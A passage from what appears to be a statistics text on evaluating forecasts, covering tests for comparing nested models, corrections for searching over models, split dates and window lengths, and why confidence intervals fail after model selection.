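$$\sqrt{\frac{m+1-2h+h(h-1)/m}{m}}.$$

With 24 forecasts, this factor is 0.98 for one month ahead and 0.52 for twelve months ahead. The second figure is lower because two years of overlapping annual forecasts contain little independent evidence.

Even for one-month-ahead forecasts, 24 months is a short test. In the earlier two-model example, the better model's expected squared error was 0.1 lower, and the monthly loss difference had a standard deviation of 0.8. Over 24 months, the test statistic has an expected value of only 0.61, while a one-sided 5 percent test rejects equal accuracy only above 1.645. The test therefore detects the difference about 15 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 396 months, or 33 years.

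The forecasts also contain errors from estimating the coefficients. West (1996) worked out how these errors affect the variance of the average loss difference. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, explain that the forecaster can ignore this effect when the test period is short relative to the estimation period. The forecaster can also ignore it when both models are estimated by least squares and compared by squared error, and neither model contains the other.

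### When one model contains the other

Many comparisons involve nested models. The electricity forecaster might ask whether adding industrial output improves a model that already uses last month's demand. If output is irrelevant, its true coefficient is zero and the two models are identical. If the coefficients were known, every loss difference and its variance would be zero. With estimated coefficients, the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano ratio both shrink towards zero as the sample grows, and the ratio no longer follows a normal distribution.

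Estimating coefficients also puts the larger model at a disadvantage. Each unnecessary coefficient estimated from *t* months of data adds about σ²/*t* to the model's expected squared error. For one such coefficient, these additions sum to about σ² log(120/96) = 0.22σ² over months 97–120, so the larger model should forecast less accurately on average even if the two models would be equally accurate with known coefficients. A test that uses normal critical values therefore rejects too rarely.

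McCracken's solution was to keep the total loss difference, divide it by the noise variance, and find new critical values:

$$T = \frac{\sum_t \left(e_{1t}^2 - e_{2t}^2\right)}{\hat\sigma^2}.$$

The original critical values came from simulations of integrals of Brownian motion. Hansen and Timmermann showed that the distribution is much simpler. If the forecaster uses the first fraction ρ of the data for initial estimation and an expanding window after that, and the noise has constant variance, then with one unnecessary coefficient *T* behaves in large samples like

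$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\left(Z_1^2 - Z_2^2\right) + \log\rho,$$

where *Z*<sub>1</sub> and *Z*<sub>2</sub> are independent standard normal variables. For a split at month 96, ρ is 0.8 and the 5 percent critical value is about 1.2. The larger model has to reduce the total squared error over the 24 months by 1.2σ², or 5 percent of the noise variance a month.

Clark and West instead remove the larger model's disadvantage month by month. If *f*<sub>1*t*</sub> and *f*<sub>2*t*</sub> are the two forecasts, their adjusted loss difference is

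$$e_{1t}^2 - \left[e_{2t}^2 - (f_{1t}-f_{2t})^2\right] = 2e_{1t}(f_{2t}-f_{1t}).$$

When the extra predictor is useless, the two models' forecasts differ only because of estimation noise. Subtracting the squared difference between the forecasts from the larger model's loss offsets the loss this noise adds. The test then divides the average adjusted difference in loss between the models by its standard error and compares the result with a one-sided normal critical value, which is approximately right in many settings.

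Suppose the smaller model forecasts demand of 100, the larger one forecasts 103, and actual demand is 101. The ordinary difference in squared errors is 1 − 4 = −3, so the larger model did worse. The adjustment adds the squared gap between the two forecasts, which gives −3 + 9 = +6. This month therefore counts in the larger model's favour in the test, because its forecast differed from the smaller model's in the right direction, even though it went too far.

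A significant result therefore means less than many users suppose. Clark and McCracken say these nested-model tests effectively check whether the extra coefficients are zero. Rejection implies that the larger model would forecast better if its coefficients were known, but the smaller model may still be more accurate when the coefficients are estimated from 120 months of data.

When the noise variance depends on the predictors, the critical values of *T* change, and Clark and McCracken recommend a bootstrap. For forecasts one month ahead, the forecaster multiplies each residual from the larger model by a random normal number and adds the result to the smaller model's fitted value. This creates artificial data in which the extra predictor is useless. Repeating the whole forecast comparison on many such datasets gives the critical value.

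### An out-of-sample test as the difference of two ordinary tests

If the hypothesis is that a coefficient is zero, the forecaster could test it directly with all 120 months. The usual choice is a Wald test, which for one coefficient divides the estimate by its standard error and squares the result. Hansen and Timmermann's 2015 paper, *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, showed that this test is closely related to comparing forecasts out of sample.

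The simplest case compares a forecast of zero with a forecast equal to the average of all past values. Let the noise variance be 1 and let *ȳ<sub>t</sub>* be the average of the first *t* observations. The Wald statistic for a true mean of zero is *W<sub>t</sub>* = *tȳ<sub>t</sub>*². Write *D<sub>t</sub>* for the loss difference in month *t*, which is *y<sub>t</sub>*² − (*y<sub>t</sub>* − *ȳ*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)². A few lines of algebra give

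$$W_t - W_{t-1} = \left(1-\frac1t\right)D_t + \frac{y_t^2}{t}.$$

So each month's loss difference is nearly the amount by which that month raises the Wald statistic, minus a term that averages about 1/*t*. When the forecaster adds up the test months, the intermediate Wald statistics cancel. For nested regressions with *q* extra coefficients and noise of constant variance, the general result is

$$T \approx W_{\text{full}} - W_{\text{initial}} + q\log\rho,$$

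where *W*<sub>full</sub> uses the whole record and *W*<sub>initial</sub> only the initial estimation period. The approximation works well in moderate samples. In Hansen and Timmermann's simulations with 200 observations, the correlation between the two sides was between 0.93 and 0.98, even though some test periods contained only 34 observations.

The out-of-sample test loses power because its statistic subtracts the evidence from the first 96 months. Suppose an extra predictor has a true coefficient three standard errors from zero in the full record. The expected Wald statistic is 1 + 9 = 10 for the full record and 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2 for the first 96 months. The table gives the power that the large-sample formulas imply for this predictor when each test has a size of 5 percent.

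| Test | Power |
|---|---|
| Wald test on all 120 months | 85% |
| Out-of-sample test, months 25–120 | 77% |
| Out-of-sample test, months 61–120 | 67% |
| Out-of-sample test, months 97–120 | 52% |

A longer test period gives more power, even though the first forecasts then come from less precisely estimated coefficients. Hansen and Timmermann calculate that testing on the last quarter of a sample instead of the last three quarters loses as much power as discarding 42 percent of the observations. They also warn against making the test period too long, because the theory requires an initial sample large enough to give well-behaved estimates.

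### The case against out-of-sample tests, and the replies

Diebold, for whom the best-known test is named, argues that comparing models out of sample usually wastes data. For nested models in a stable environment, a full-sample test of the extra coefficients uses all the data, so an out-of-sample test has less power and no offsetting benefit. Defenders of out-of-sample tests give three main replies.

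Forecasters want to know how a model performs with estimated coefficients, which is a different question from whether a coefficient is zero. Giacomini and White developed a test for the first question in 2006. They keep the estimation window at a fixed, fairly short length, so that estimation error never disappears, and compare the average loss difference with a normal distribution. The test also works for nested models, but it doesn't allow an expanding estimation window.

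The reply is not very convincing for simple regressions. A predictor is worth including only if its true coefficient is more than one full-sample standard error from zero, as the earlier risk calculations showed. A forecaster can test that on all the data by requiring an estimate at least 2.65 standard errors from zero instead of the usual 1.96. The reply is more convincing for machine-learning models, which have no coefficient to test, and for data that agencies later revise, because a full-sample test normally uses only the revised figures.

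Another reason to look at later data separately is that a predictor can stop being useful. Suppose industrial output helped to predict demand until month 96 but not afterwards. If the effect had lasted, the expected coefficient in the full 120-month record would have been four standard errors from zero. Because the effect is absent from the last 24 months, the expected coefficient falls to 3.2 standard errors from zero. A full-sample test would still find the predictor significant 89 percent of the time, although it no longer helps to forecast month 121. In months 97–120, the model with output would usually forecast less accurately than the model without it.

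A test period can reveal only changes that occur within it, and one average over 24 months can hide a change halfway through. If a predictor becomes useful only near the end of the record, its coefficient, estimated on an expanding window, will adjust slowly, so the out-of-sample comparison may miss the predictor's value.

The third reply is that separate test data protect against overfitting. If the forecaster tries eleven useless predictors, unrelated to one another, on the full record, at least one will pass a 5 percent test 43 percent of the time. If the forecaster picks one using months 1–96 and tests its coefficient once on months 97–120 alone, the false-positive rate stays at 5 percent.

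When the number of candidates is known, the forecaster can correct for the search without holding data back. Dividing the 5 percent significance level by eleven, the number of candidates, raises the threshold on the full record to 2.84 standard errors. A predictor with a true coefficient of three standard errors then passes 56 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent in an uncorrected test on the last 24 months alone. Holding data back is more useful when nobody can count everything the analyst tried. Hansen and Timmermann accept the real-time and overfitting arguments for doing so, but point out that it reduces statistical power. It also protects against overfitting only if the test data are used once.

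### Allowing for a search over many models

Forecasters often compare many models on the test data and report the winner. An ordinary Diebold–Mariano test of that winner ignores the search. White's Reality Check, published in 2000, tests the hypothesis that none of the models has a lower expected loss than the benchmark. It works as follows:

1. For each model, calculate the average amount by which its loss was lower than the benchmark's over the test period, and record the largest of these averages.
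2. Resample blocks of test months, using the same months for every model.
3. In each resample, recalculate every model's average advantage, subtract its original average, and record the largest result.
4. Take as the p-value the share of resamples in which this largest result exceeds the one from the real data.

Subtracting the original averages makes every model perform as well as the benchmark, on average, in the artificial data. The resamples therefore show how well the luckiest of several equally good models would appear to do. Each resample uses the same months for every model, so the method also accounts for similarity between models, and ten nearly identical models count as little more than one.

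Including poor models can leave the test with almost no power. Suppose the average advantage of one good model has a standard error of 0.1, while that of a poor model has a standard error of 1. Step 3 sets the poor model's average to zero, so its more variable results account for most of the largest values. The 5 percent threshold is then about 1.6, and the good model would need an advantage of 16 of its own standard errors to reach it.

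Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability (SPA) reduces this problem. It divides each model's advantage by its standard error and gives less influence to models that clearly did worse than the benchmark. In the example, the threshold for the good model falls to about two standard errors.

### False and missed successes in a simulation

Gogas compared these rules on artificial data, where the right answer is known. Each dataset had 300 monthly observations of a target and five predictors, with the last 60 months reserved for testing. Gogas used expanding-window cross-validation on the first 240 months to choose among ten models that forecast one month ahead, and repeated this on 100 datasets for each of four designs.

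In two designs the target was a random walk, so no model could truly beat a forecast of no change. The predictors were either persistent series unrelated to the target or random walks. In the other two designs, one predictor explained 5 percent (a weak signal) or 30 percent (a strong signal) of the variance of next month's change. The table gives the percentage of datasets in which each rule indicated a success.

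| Rule for declaring success | Random walk, unrelated predictors | Random walk, random-walk predictors | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test *R*² of the selected model is at least 0.5 | 92 | 95 | 100 | 99 |
| Best model on the test data beats the random walk | 32 | 32 | 49 | 87 |
| Model selected by cross-validation beats it, no formal test | 25 | 21 | 41 | 81 |
| Same model, Diebold–Mariano test at 5% | 0 | 1 | 5 | 36 |
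| Same model, Clark–West test at 5% | 7 | 13 | 23 | 85 |
| SPA test over all ten models at 5% | 1 | 5 | 9 | 43 |
| Reality Check over all ten models at 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A high *R*² is not evidence here that a model beats the benchmark, because a persistent series is easy to track using its last value. In the random-walk datasets, selecting on earlier data instead of the test data reduces the rate of false successes only from 32 percent to between 21 and 25 percent, since even a single model can beat the benchmark by luck. Adding the Diebold–Mariano test lowers the rate to 0 or 1 percent, well below the nominal 5 percent, as the theory of nested models predicts.

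This caution often means missing real signals. Selecting on training data and then applying a formal test detected the strong signal 36 percent of the time and the weak one 5 percent. Much of the difficulty comes from the short test period. Even a forecaster who knew the true coefficients would detect the strong signal only about 60 percent of the time with the Diebold–Mariano test, by a rough calculation that treats the months as independent. Estimation and selection errors reduce this further. Finding "no significant improvement" in 60 months is therefore weak evidence that no improvement exists.

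The Clark–West test detected the strong signal far more often, in 85 percent of datasets. Its false success rate was 7 percent with unrelated predictors, which is compatible with the intended 5 percent, but 13 percent with random-walk predictors, which is too high to attribute to chance with 100 datasets. Gogas therefore reports the test only as supporting evidence. The SPA test had a false success rate of 5 percent or less and detected the strong signal somewhat more often than the Diebold–Mariano test, while the Reality Check never rejected the null hypothesis.

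The simulation also revealed an error in Gogas's own software. When no model beat the benchmark, the SPA p-value should have been 1, but the program reported a value close to 0. Before it was corrected, the error produced false successes in 22 percent of the random-walk datasets in one design and 32 percent in the other. Earlier checks had missed it because they covered only cases in which at least one model beat the benchmark.

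Real series show a similar gap between apparent and significant improvements. In Gogas's M4 series, with the target in levels, the selected model beat the benchmark one month ahead in 69 percent of series, but significantly in only 44 percent. Twelve months ahead, it was significantly better in only 8 percent. The tree-based method's 19 percent gain on US unemployment twelve months ahead was also not significant at the 10 percent level when all ten models were tested together. Even with 182 test forecasts, the p-value was 0.12 in the SPA test and 0.66 in the Reality Check.

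### Choosing the split date after seeing the results

The Reality Check corrects for trying many models on one test period. A researcher can also test a single model with different split dates and report only the most favourable result. With 120 months of data and at least 12 months on either side of the split, there are 97 possible dates.

Hansen and Timmermann calculated how trying many split dates affects a test of nested models. They let the split fall anywhere from 10 to 90 percent of the way through the sample and assumed that the extra predictors were useless. At least one split date gave a p-value below 5 percent in 15 percent of samples with one extra coefficient, and in 22 percent with five. If the tests at 97 dates were independent, the rate would be above 99 percent, but the test periods overlap so much that their results are closely related.

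When a researcher searches over split dates, false positives are most likely at late splits, which leave a short test period. In a 120-month sample, moving the split from month 108 to month 96 doubles the test period from 12 to 24 months, while moving it from month 24 to month 12 extends it only from 96 to 108. The results therefore vary most among late split dates. Searching only between 80 and 90 percent of the sample was enough to raise the false-positive rate above 10 percent. A real and fairly strong effect tends to give its smallest p-value at an early split, because short test periods have low power.

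Published p-values contain the same bias if earlier studies tried several split dates and later authors adopted the one that seemed to work, even if those authors did not search deliberately themselves.

Hansen and Timmermann propose calculating the p-value at every split date and comparing the smallest with a stricter threshold. They use p-values because the raw statistic's distribution changes with the split date, so taking its largest value would give some dates more influence than others. For an overall size of 5 percent, the smallest p-value must fall below 1.3 percent with one extra coefficient and 1.1 percent with two. The printed threshold for three or more is 0.1 percent, which conflicts with the paper's own rejection rates. With five extra coefficients, a nominal 1 percent test rejects 5.5 percent of the time, which implies a threshold of roughly 0.9 percent.

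### Stock returns and inflation

The correction changes the conclusion in a well-known forecasting problem. Hansen and Timmermann used 1,020 monthly returns on the S&P 500 share index, from January 1926 to December 2010. The benchmark model predicted each return using the average of past returns. The larger model added the default spread, the gap between interest rates on riskier and safer corporate bonds.

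The initial estimation sample had to contain at least 102 months, so the start of the test period ranged from July 1934 to May 2002. For starting dates between the early 1950s and early 1970s, the p-values were consistently below 5 to 10 percent, so a researcher would often have reported that the spread predicts returns. Starting dates before or after that range gave no significant result. Much of the evidence came from the early 1970s, around the first oil shock, and a test starting after the mid-1970s excluded it.

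The smallest p-value at any split date was 0.034, which would be significant at the 5 percent level if that date had been the only one tried. After allowing for the search across split dates, the p-value thresholds for one extra coefficient are 0.013 at the 5 percent level, 0.029 at 10 percent and 0.073 at 20 percent. The adjusted p-value is therefore about 11 percent, which is not significant at any conventional level.

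The dividend yield, which is the past year's dividends divided by the share price, did better. Its smallest p-value was below 0.001 and remained significant after the adjustment. The evidence was strongest when the test period began in the mid-1930s, or in the late 1990s or later.

In a second application, they tested whether four summary measures of 131 economic series improved forecasts of US inflation. The smallest p-value across split dates was about 0.02, which is not significant at the 5 percent level after the correction for split dates. Because monetary policy changed sharply between 1979 and 1982, they repeated the analysis with data from 1983 onwards. The smallest p-value was then 0.035, which is not significant even at the 10 percent level after the same correction.

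### Tests across window lengths

The length of a rolling window creates the same problem as the split date. Studies of monthly exchange rates have used windows of 93, 120 and 216 observations, and each study usually reports only one. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that researchers who try many lengths may report one that did well by chance, while those who try only one may miss real predictability that another length would have revealed.

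Some tests calculate the usual statistic for every window length from, for example, 15 to 85 percent of the sample. One test uses the largest value, and its critical values allow for a researcher who reports only the best result. Another uses the average, with its own critical values, and suits a researcher who has no reason to prefer any particular length.

Hansen and Timmermann's tests compare nested models estimated with an expanding window. Rossi and Inoue also cover rolling and fixed windows, non-nested models, and tests of whether forecasts are biased. Hansen and Timmermann's narrower setting let them work out exactly how power depends on the split date. They also use p-values, which put all the dates on the same scale, whereas the largest of several raw statistics may come mostly from the window lengths at which the statistic varies most.

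Short windows of fixed length need a different approach, because the hypothesis changes with the length. Suppose a series has a true mean of 0.2 and noise with variance 1. Forecasting zero adds 0.04 to the expected squared error, from bias, and forecasting the average of the last *R* observations adds 1/*R*, from estimation error. The two forecasts are therefore equally accurate only when *R* = 25. Zero is more accurate with a shorter window, and the average is more accurate with a longer one. For the Giacomini–White hypothesis, Rossi and Inoue therefore use the statistic closest to zero, and reject only if the two forecasts differ significantly at every length considered.

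When they applied their methods to exchange rates, they found much stronger evidence that economic models beat a random walk once they considered several window lengths. Several of the improvements appeared with short windows, and they think this may be because the relationships change over time. Searching across windows can therefore reveal predictability as well as expose false claims, provided that the critical values account for the search.

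Tests using those critical values can reject a true null hypothesis too often when the predictor is very persistent. Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, simulated 1,200 observations with a predictor that behaved like the ratio of dividends to share prices. At a nominal 5 percent level, Rossi and Inoue's average test rejected a true null hypothesis 9.81 percent of the time and their maximum test 13.25 percent. Such a predictor changes slowly, and its unexpected changes are closely related to unexpected returns. The tabulated critical values do not take this into account. Kolev and Karapandza expect the same problem with Hansen and Timmermann's test, so that test's strong result for the dividend yield may overstate the evidence.

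They instead obtain the critical values from 9,999 artificial datasets that keep these features but contain no predictability. They applied this method to 21 predictors of the return on shares above the risk-free interest rate, letting the split fall anywhere between 5 and 95 percent of the way through the sample. Returns appeared predictable with some splits but not with others. They recommend plotting the p-value for every split date so that readers can see how much a result depends on the date chosen.

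The bootstrap can also account for searching over both predictors and split dates. Kolev and Karapandza tested all 21 predictors jointly and rejected the hypothesis that none predicts returns. When they took the mean or maximum over all split dates, the out-of-sample results broadly agreed with full-sample tests. In their data, much of the apparent conflict between the two kinds of test came from the choice of split date.

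## Why standard confidence intervals and tests fail after model selection

Regression software does not adjust the confidence intervals it prints for a search over models, whereas the Reality Check and the split-date corrections do adjust for a search over forecasts. If the forecaster used AIC to select industrial output for the electricity model, the software prints the same interval for the coefficient on industrial output as it would if the forecaster had never considered another model.

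### What the usual interval assumes

Classical theory requires the analyst to make every modelling decision independently of the data used for inference, as Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018) explain in *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*. For a model *M* fixed in this way, the least-squares estimates are approximately normal in large samples:

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\beta_M-\beta_M)\to N(0,V_M).$$

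Here β<sub>*M*</sub> contains the coefficients that model *M* would have with unlimited data, and *V<sub>M</sub>* is a variance matrix that the analyst can estimate. The result holds even if the model isn't true. For one coefficient, it gives the usual 95 percent interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A 5 percent test rejects a coefficient of zero when this interval excludes zero, so anything that makes the interval unreliable also makes the test unreliable.

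When the forecaster uses the data to choose *M*, the theorem no longer applies, because it assumes the same model is used in every possible sample, and the forecaster would have chosen different models in different samples. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, quote a warning about this problem from 1949 and Leo Breiman's later description of the practice as "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

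### One coefficient that AIC may drop

The simplest case is again a single doubtful predictor, with a true coefficient of *b* standard errors and a normal estimate *Y* on the same scale. Under AIC's √2 rule, the estimate after selection is

$$\tilde b=\begin{cases}Y & \text{if } |Y|>\sqrt2,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Its distribution has two parts. It equals exactly zero with probability

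$$P(\tilde b=0)=\Phi(\sqrt2-b)-\Phi(-\sqrt2-b),$$

and beyond ±√2 it has the ordinary normal density φ(*y* − *b*). Between zero and the cut-off on either side there is nothing. If *b* is 1, the distribution has a spike of 65 percent at zero and a gap from there to 1.41, and the true value lies inside the gap. Every non-zero estimate is then wrong by at least 0.41 standard errors. More data do not make this distribution look more normal unless they also make *b* larger.

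Suppose AIC keeps the predictor and the forecaster reports *Y* ± 1.96. The coverage among such samples is

$$\frac{P\left(|Y-b|\le1.96\ \text{and}\ |Y|>\sqrt2\right)}{P\left(|Y|>\sqrt2\right)}.$$

For a useless predictor, *b* is 0. AIC keeps such a predictor in 15.7 percent of samples. In 5 percent of all samples, the estimate is both kept and more than 1.96 from zero, so the interval misses the true value. When AIC keeps the predictor, the interval therefore contains the true value in (15.7 − 5)/15.7 = 68 percent of samples. In the other 32 percent, the useless predictor looks significant at the 5 percent level.

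| True coefficient, in standard errors | AIC keeps it | Average estimate when kept | Coverage when kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0.0 | 68.2% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 1.5 | 76.0% |
| 1 | 35% | 2.0 | 90.5% |
| 2 | 72% | 2.5 | 96.5% |
| 3 | 94% | 3.1 | 97.4% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 4.0 | 95.5% |

When AIC keeps a coefficient whose true value is one standard error, the estimate is two standard errors on average. For true values of two or three standard errors, the usual 95 percent interval covers the coefficient more than 95 percent of the time, because selection removes low estimates whose intervals would have missed it. Coverage after selection therefore depends on the coefficient the forecaster is trying to estimate.

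These figures describe conditional coverage, which is coverage among the samples that led to the same choice. Unconditional coverage averages over all samples, so it also depends on what the forecaster reports when AIC drops the predictor. If the forecaster then reports a coefficient of exactly zero, with no margin of error, the report is wrong whenever *b* is not zero, and unconditional coverage at *b* = 1 is only 31 percent.

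Neufeld and colleagues show how much overall coverage can differ from coverage conditional on which candidate was selected. They simulated several candidates, one with a true mean of 4 and the rest with means of zero, and computed the usual 90 percent interval for whichever candidate had the largest estimate. Coverage was 85 percent overall, 94 percent when the procedure picked the true winner, and 0 percent when it picked any other candidate. They prefer conditional coverage because an interval with good average coverage may still fail exactly when the choice was wrong. In a similar simulation with no real differences between the candidates, the 90 percent interval for the apparent winner contained its true mean less than 1 percent of the time. With strong differences, it did so 89 percent of the time.

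### Damage to a coefficient that was never in doubt

Selection can also invalidate the confidence interval for a predictor that is always in the model. Suppose the forecaster always includes last month's demand and uses AIC only to decide whether to include industrial output, and that the two predictors have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8.

Dropping output makes the coefficient on last month's demand look more precise. Its standard error falls to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of what it was, because the regression no longer includes two similar predictors. But the coefficient now also includes part of output's effect. If output's true coefficient is *b* standard errors, the coefficient on last month's demand shifts by 0.8*b* of its old standard errors, or 1.33*b* of its new ones. With *b* = 1.5, the shift is 2 new standard errors, and an interval of ±1.96 standard errors contains the original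 coefficient only 48 percent of the time. AIC drops output in 46 percent of samples when *b* = 1.5.

The second column of the table gives the resulting coverage over all samples. The third gives coverage of a different target, the coefficient on last month's demand if the selected model were fitted to unlimited data.

| True coefficient of output, in standard errors | Coverage of the coefficient with output held fixed | Coverage of the selected model's own coefficient |
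|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 80% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 | 91% | 96% |
| 4 | 95% | 95% |

Coverage in the second column is low mostly because the coefficient changes meaning from one model to the other. Kuchibhotla and colleagues point out that the same predictor generally has different true coefficients in different models, and they design their intervals to cover the coefficient in the selected model. Those intervals suit a forecaster who wants to summarize how demand moves with its previous value, but not an analyst who wants the effect of last month's demand at a given level of output and drops output only because its estimate was insignificant. The third column does not show that coverage is adequate in general, because it averages over both choices in a problem with only two models. When output is useless but AIC keeps it, coverage for last month's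 demand is only 76 percent.

### The argument from consistent selection

One defence of the usual intervals relies on consistent criteria such as BIC, which eventually find the true model. Let *M*\* be the true model and M̂ the selected one. The estimate after selection differs from the estimate in *M*\* only when M̂ differs from *M*\*, so for any value *t* the two distribution functions satisfy

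$$\left|P(\text{estimate after selection}\le t)-P(\text{estimate in }M^*\le t)\right|\le P(\hat M\ne M^*).$$

For a consistent criterion, the right-hand side goes to zero as the sample grows. On this argument, a forecaster with a large enough sample can treat the selected model as if it had been fixed from the start.

Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, call this conclusion a myth. The inequality is correct, but how large a sample is "large enough" depends on the unknown coefficient. With 120 observations, the coefficient of 0.2 from the earlier example lies almost exactly at BIC's cut-off of 2.19 standard errors, so BIC drops it about half the time. With 12,000 observations, the cut-off rises to 3.06 standard errors, but the coefficient is far above it and BIC almost never drops it. A coefficient of 0.028 is now at the cut-off. The approximation eventually becomes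 accurate for any fixed coefficient, but at every sample size it is poor for some coefficients, which means that the convergence is pointwise but not uniform.

The next table returns to the example with correlated predictors and looks at the confidence interval for the coefficient on last month's demand, with output held fixed. It gives the interval's lowest coverage over all possible values of output's coefficient.

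| Observations | Lowest coverage with AIC | Lowest coverage with BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 73% | 54% |
| 12,000 | 73% | 30% |
| 1,200,000 | 73% | 16% |

After selection by BIC, the worst-case coverage of the usual confidence interval falls as the sample grows, even though BIC is a consistent criterion. BIC's cut-off rises with the sample size, so it can drop coefficients that are larger relative to their standard errors, and the bias from omitting them, measured in the same units, also grows. *Confidence Sets Based on Sparse Estimators Are Necessarily Large* (Pötscher, 2007) collects earlier results of this kind, in which the interval's coverage approaches the nominal level at each fixed parameter value, but its minimum coverage across parameter values falls to zero.

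Widening the interval can restore coverage, but it may have to be much wider, as the case of one doubtful predictor shows. Suppose the forecaster wants an interval of fixed half-width *a*, in standard errors, centred on the estimate after selection. When the criterion drops the predictor, the estimate is zero, so the interval runs from −*a* to *a* and misses any larger coefficient. A criterion with cut-off *c* drops a coefficient just below *c* + 1.64 slightly more than 5 percent of the time, so 95 percent coverage requires *a* to be at least *c* + 1.64. With BIC, this minimum is 3.8 for 120 observations and 4.7 for 12,000, compared with 1.96 if the forecaster always kept the predictor. An estimator that sets coefficients exactly to zero therefore looks more precise than one that doesn't, but it needs a wider interval for the same coverage.

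### What cannot be estimated

The normal approximation fails after selection, and building an interval from an estimate of the true post-selection distribution is not a reliable substitute. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?*, prove that no method can estimate this distribution reliably at all parameter values, however large the sample.

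With one predictor, the spike at zero has a height of 84 percent when *b* is 0 and 65 percent when *b* is 1, so the forecaster has to know which case applies to estimate the height. But the data provide only one noisy measurement of *b*, called *Y*, with a standard error of 1, and the best rule that is equally accurate in both cases picks the right one 69 percent of the time. More data make any fixed coefficient easier to distinguish from zero, but the coefficient that corresponds to *b* = 1 shrinks as the sample grows, so the two cases remain just as hard to tell apart. Substituting *Y* for *b* in the formula for the spike's height works badly. When *b* is 1, *Y* falls between 0 and 2 in about two thirds of samples, and the estimated height over that range runs from 84 down to 28 percent.

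For the general result, let *G*<sub>*n*,θ</sub>(*t*) be the probability that the error of the estimate after selection, multiplied by √*n*, is at most *t* when the true coefficients are θ. Consistent estimators of this probability exist, and Leeb and Pötscher construct one. But any consistent estimator *Ĝ<sub>n</sub>*(*t*) also satisfies

$$\sup_{\|\vartheta-\theta\|<r/\sqrt n}P_{\vartheta}\left(\left|\hat G_n(t)-G_{n,\vartheta}(t)\right|>\delta\right)\to1$$

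for some positive *r* and δ that do not depend on the estimator, at values θ where one of the candidate coefficients is zero. Within a distance of θ that shrinks like 1/√*n*, there are always coefficients for which the estimated probability is almost certain to be wrong by more than δ. Giving up consistency helps only in part. For any estimator at all, the worst-case probability of an error larger than δ stays above zero in large samples, and its limit is at least one half when δ is small enough.

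The theorem covers normal linear regression with selection by AIC, by cut-offs such as √2, or by a sequence of tests that starts from the largest model. The candidate models need not be nested. The theorem applies to individual coefficients and linear combinations of them, including a model's estimate of expected demand. Leeb and Pötscher obtain similar results for the bias and mean squared error of the estimate, and argue that the proof extends to nonlinear models and dependent data under standard conditions.

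The theorem also covers resampling, because it allows the estimator to use random numbers. The standard bootstrap generally fails even at a fixed parameter value, where its estimate stays random however large the sample. Subsampling, which draws smaller samples without replacement, is typically consistent but has the same worst case as every other method. Leeb and Pötscher call several published claims that a bootstrap is valid after this kind of selection "at least unsubstantiated".

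The usual normal distribution is still accurate after selection, whatever the true coefficients are, for the coefficient of a predictor that always stays in the model and is uncorrelated in large samples with all the doubtful ones. Leeb and Pötscher point out that this is exactly the case in which the choice of model does not affect that coefficient. The forecaster could also rely on the normal distribution if every doubtful coefficient were known to be larger than some fixed amount, but then there would be little need to select.

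In *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?*, Leeb and Pötscher (2006) prove a similar result for an estimator's distribution across only the samples that lead to the selected model, which a forecaster could argue are the only relevant ones. When a sequence of tests selects the model, the worst-case probability of a sizeable error in estimating this distribution is at least the limiting probability of selecting the larger model in question. That limiting probability is 16 percent with a cut-off of √2 and one doubtful predictor. Among the samples that select the larger model, the lower bound on the worst-case probability of such an error can be as high as 1.

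Leeb and Pötscher say explicitly that their result does not rule out valid inference after selection. A 95 percent interval needs coverage of at least 95 percent at every parameter value, and a forecaster can guarantee that without knowing the estimate's distribution. The interval from the regression with all the predictors has this coverage because that model was fixed in advance, but in the correlated example it is 1.67 times as wide as the interval from the smaller model. Strict splits, simultaneous intervals and conditional intervals are all attempts to provide valid inference with less loss of precision.

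### Some selection rules do little harm

The examples with AIC are severe partly because whether the forecaster reports an estimate depends on the estimate itself. In *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations*, Stensrud (2026) calculated the actual coverage of nominal 95 percent confidence intervals under selection rules that medical researchers could plausibly use. Target trial emulation means analysing existing patient records as if they came from a specified randomized trial. Researchers often revise the specification after looking at the records, for instance because the database lacks an outcome or a regression fails to converge.

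| Rule for choosing the analysis | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Use the one planned alternative outcome, because the database lacks the first choice | 95.0% |
| Fit 16 valid models and report the one with the smallest standard error | 93.4% |
| Keep a flexible model only if its residual standard deviation is small | 93.4% when kept |
| Report a smaller model if its estimate is close to the full model's | 92.8% |
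| The same rule when the smaller model is biased | 90.1% |

The choice in the first row does no harm because it does not depend on the values in the data. The second rule picks intervals that are short by luck. Its effect depends on the sample size. The figure of 93.4 percent assumes 200 patients in each treatment group, and it falls to 89.1 percent with 20. Stensrud treats the 16 standard errors as independent, which exaggerates the effect, because different models fitted to the same patients tend to have similar standard errors.

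The third row is not comparable with the others because it describes only the 8 percent of samples in which the flexible model passes the check. If the simpler model used in the remaining samples has a valid interval, the whole procedure has 94.9 percent coverage.

Under the fourth rule, the researcher reports a simpler model only if the answer barely changes. This can reduce coverage even when the average bias is small. In Stensrud's example, the standard errors are 1 for the full estimate and 0.5 for the smaller model's estimate, and the correlation between the estimates is 0.5. The researcher reports the smaller model if the two estimates differ by no more than 0.5, which happens 44 percent of the time. When they differ by more, the researcher reports the noisier full estimate, which is often the one that is far off. If the smaller model has a bias of 0.4, the average bias of the reported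 estimate is only 0.02, but coverage drops to 90.1 percent.

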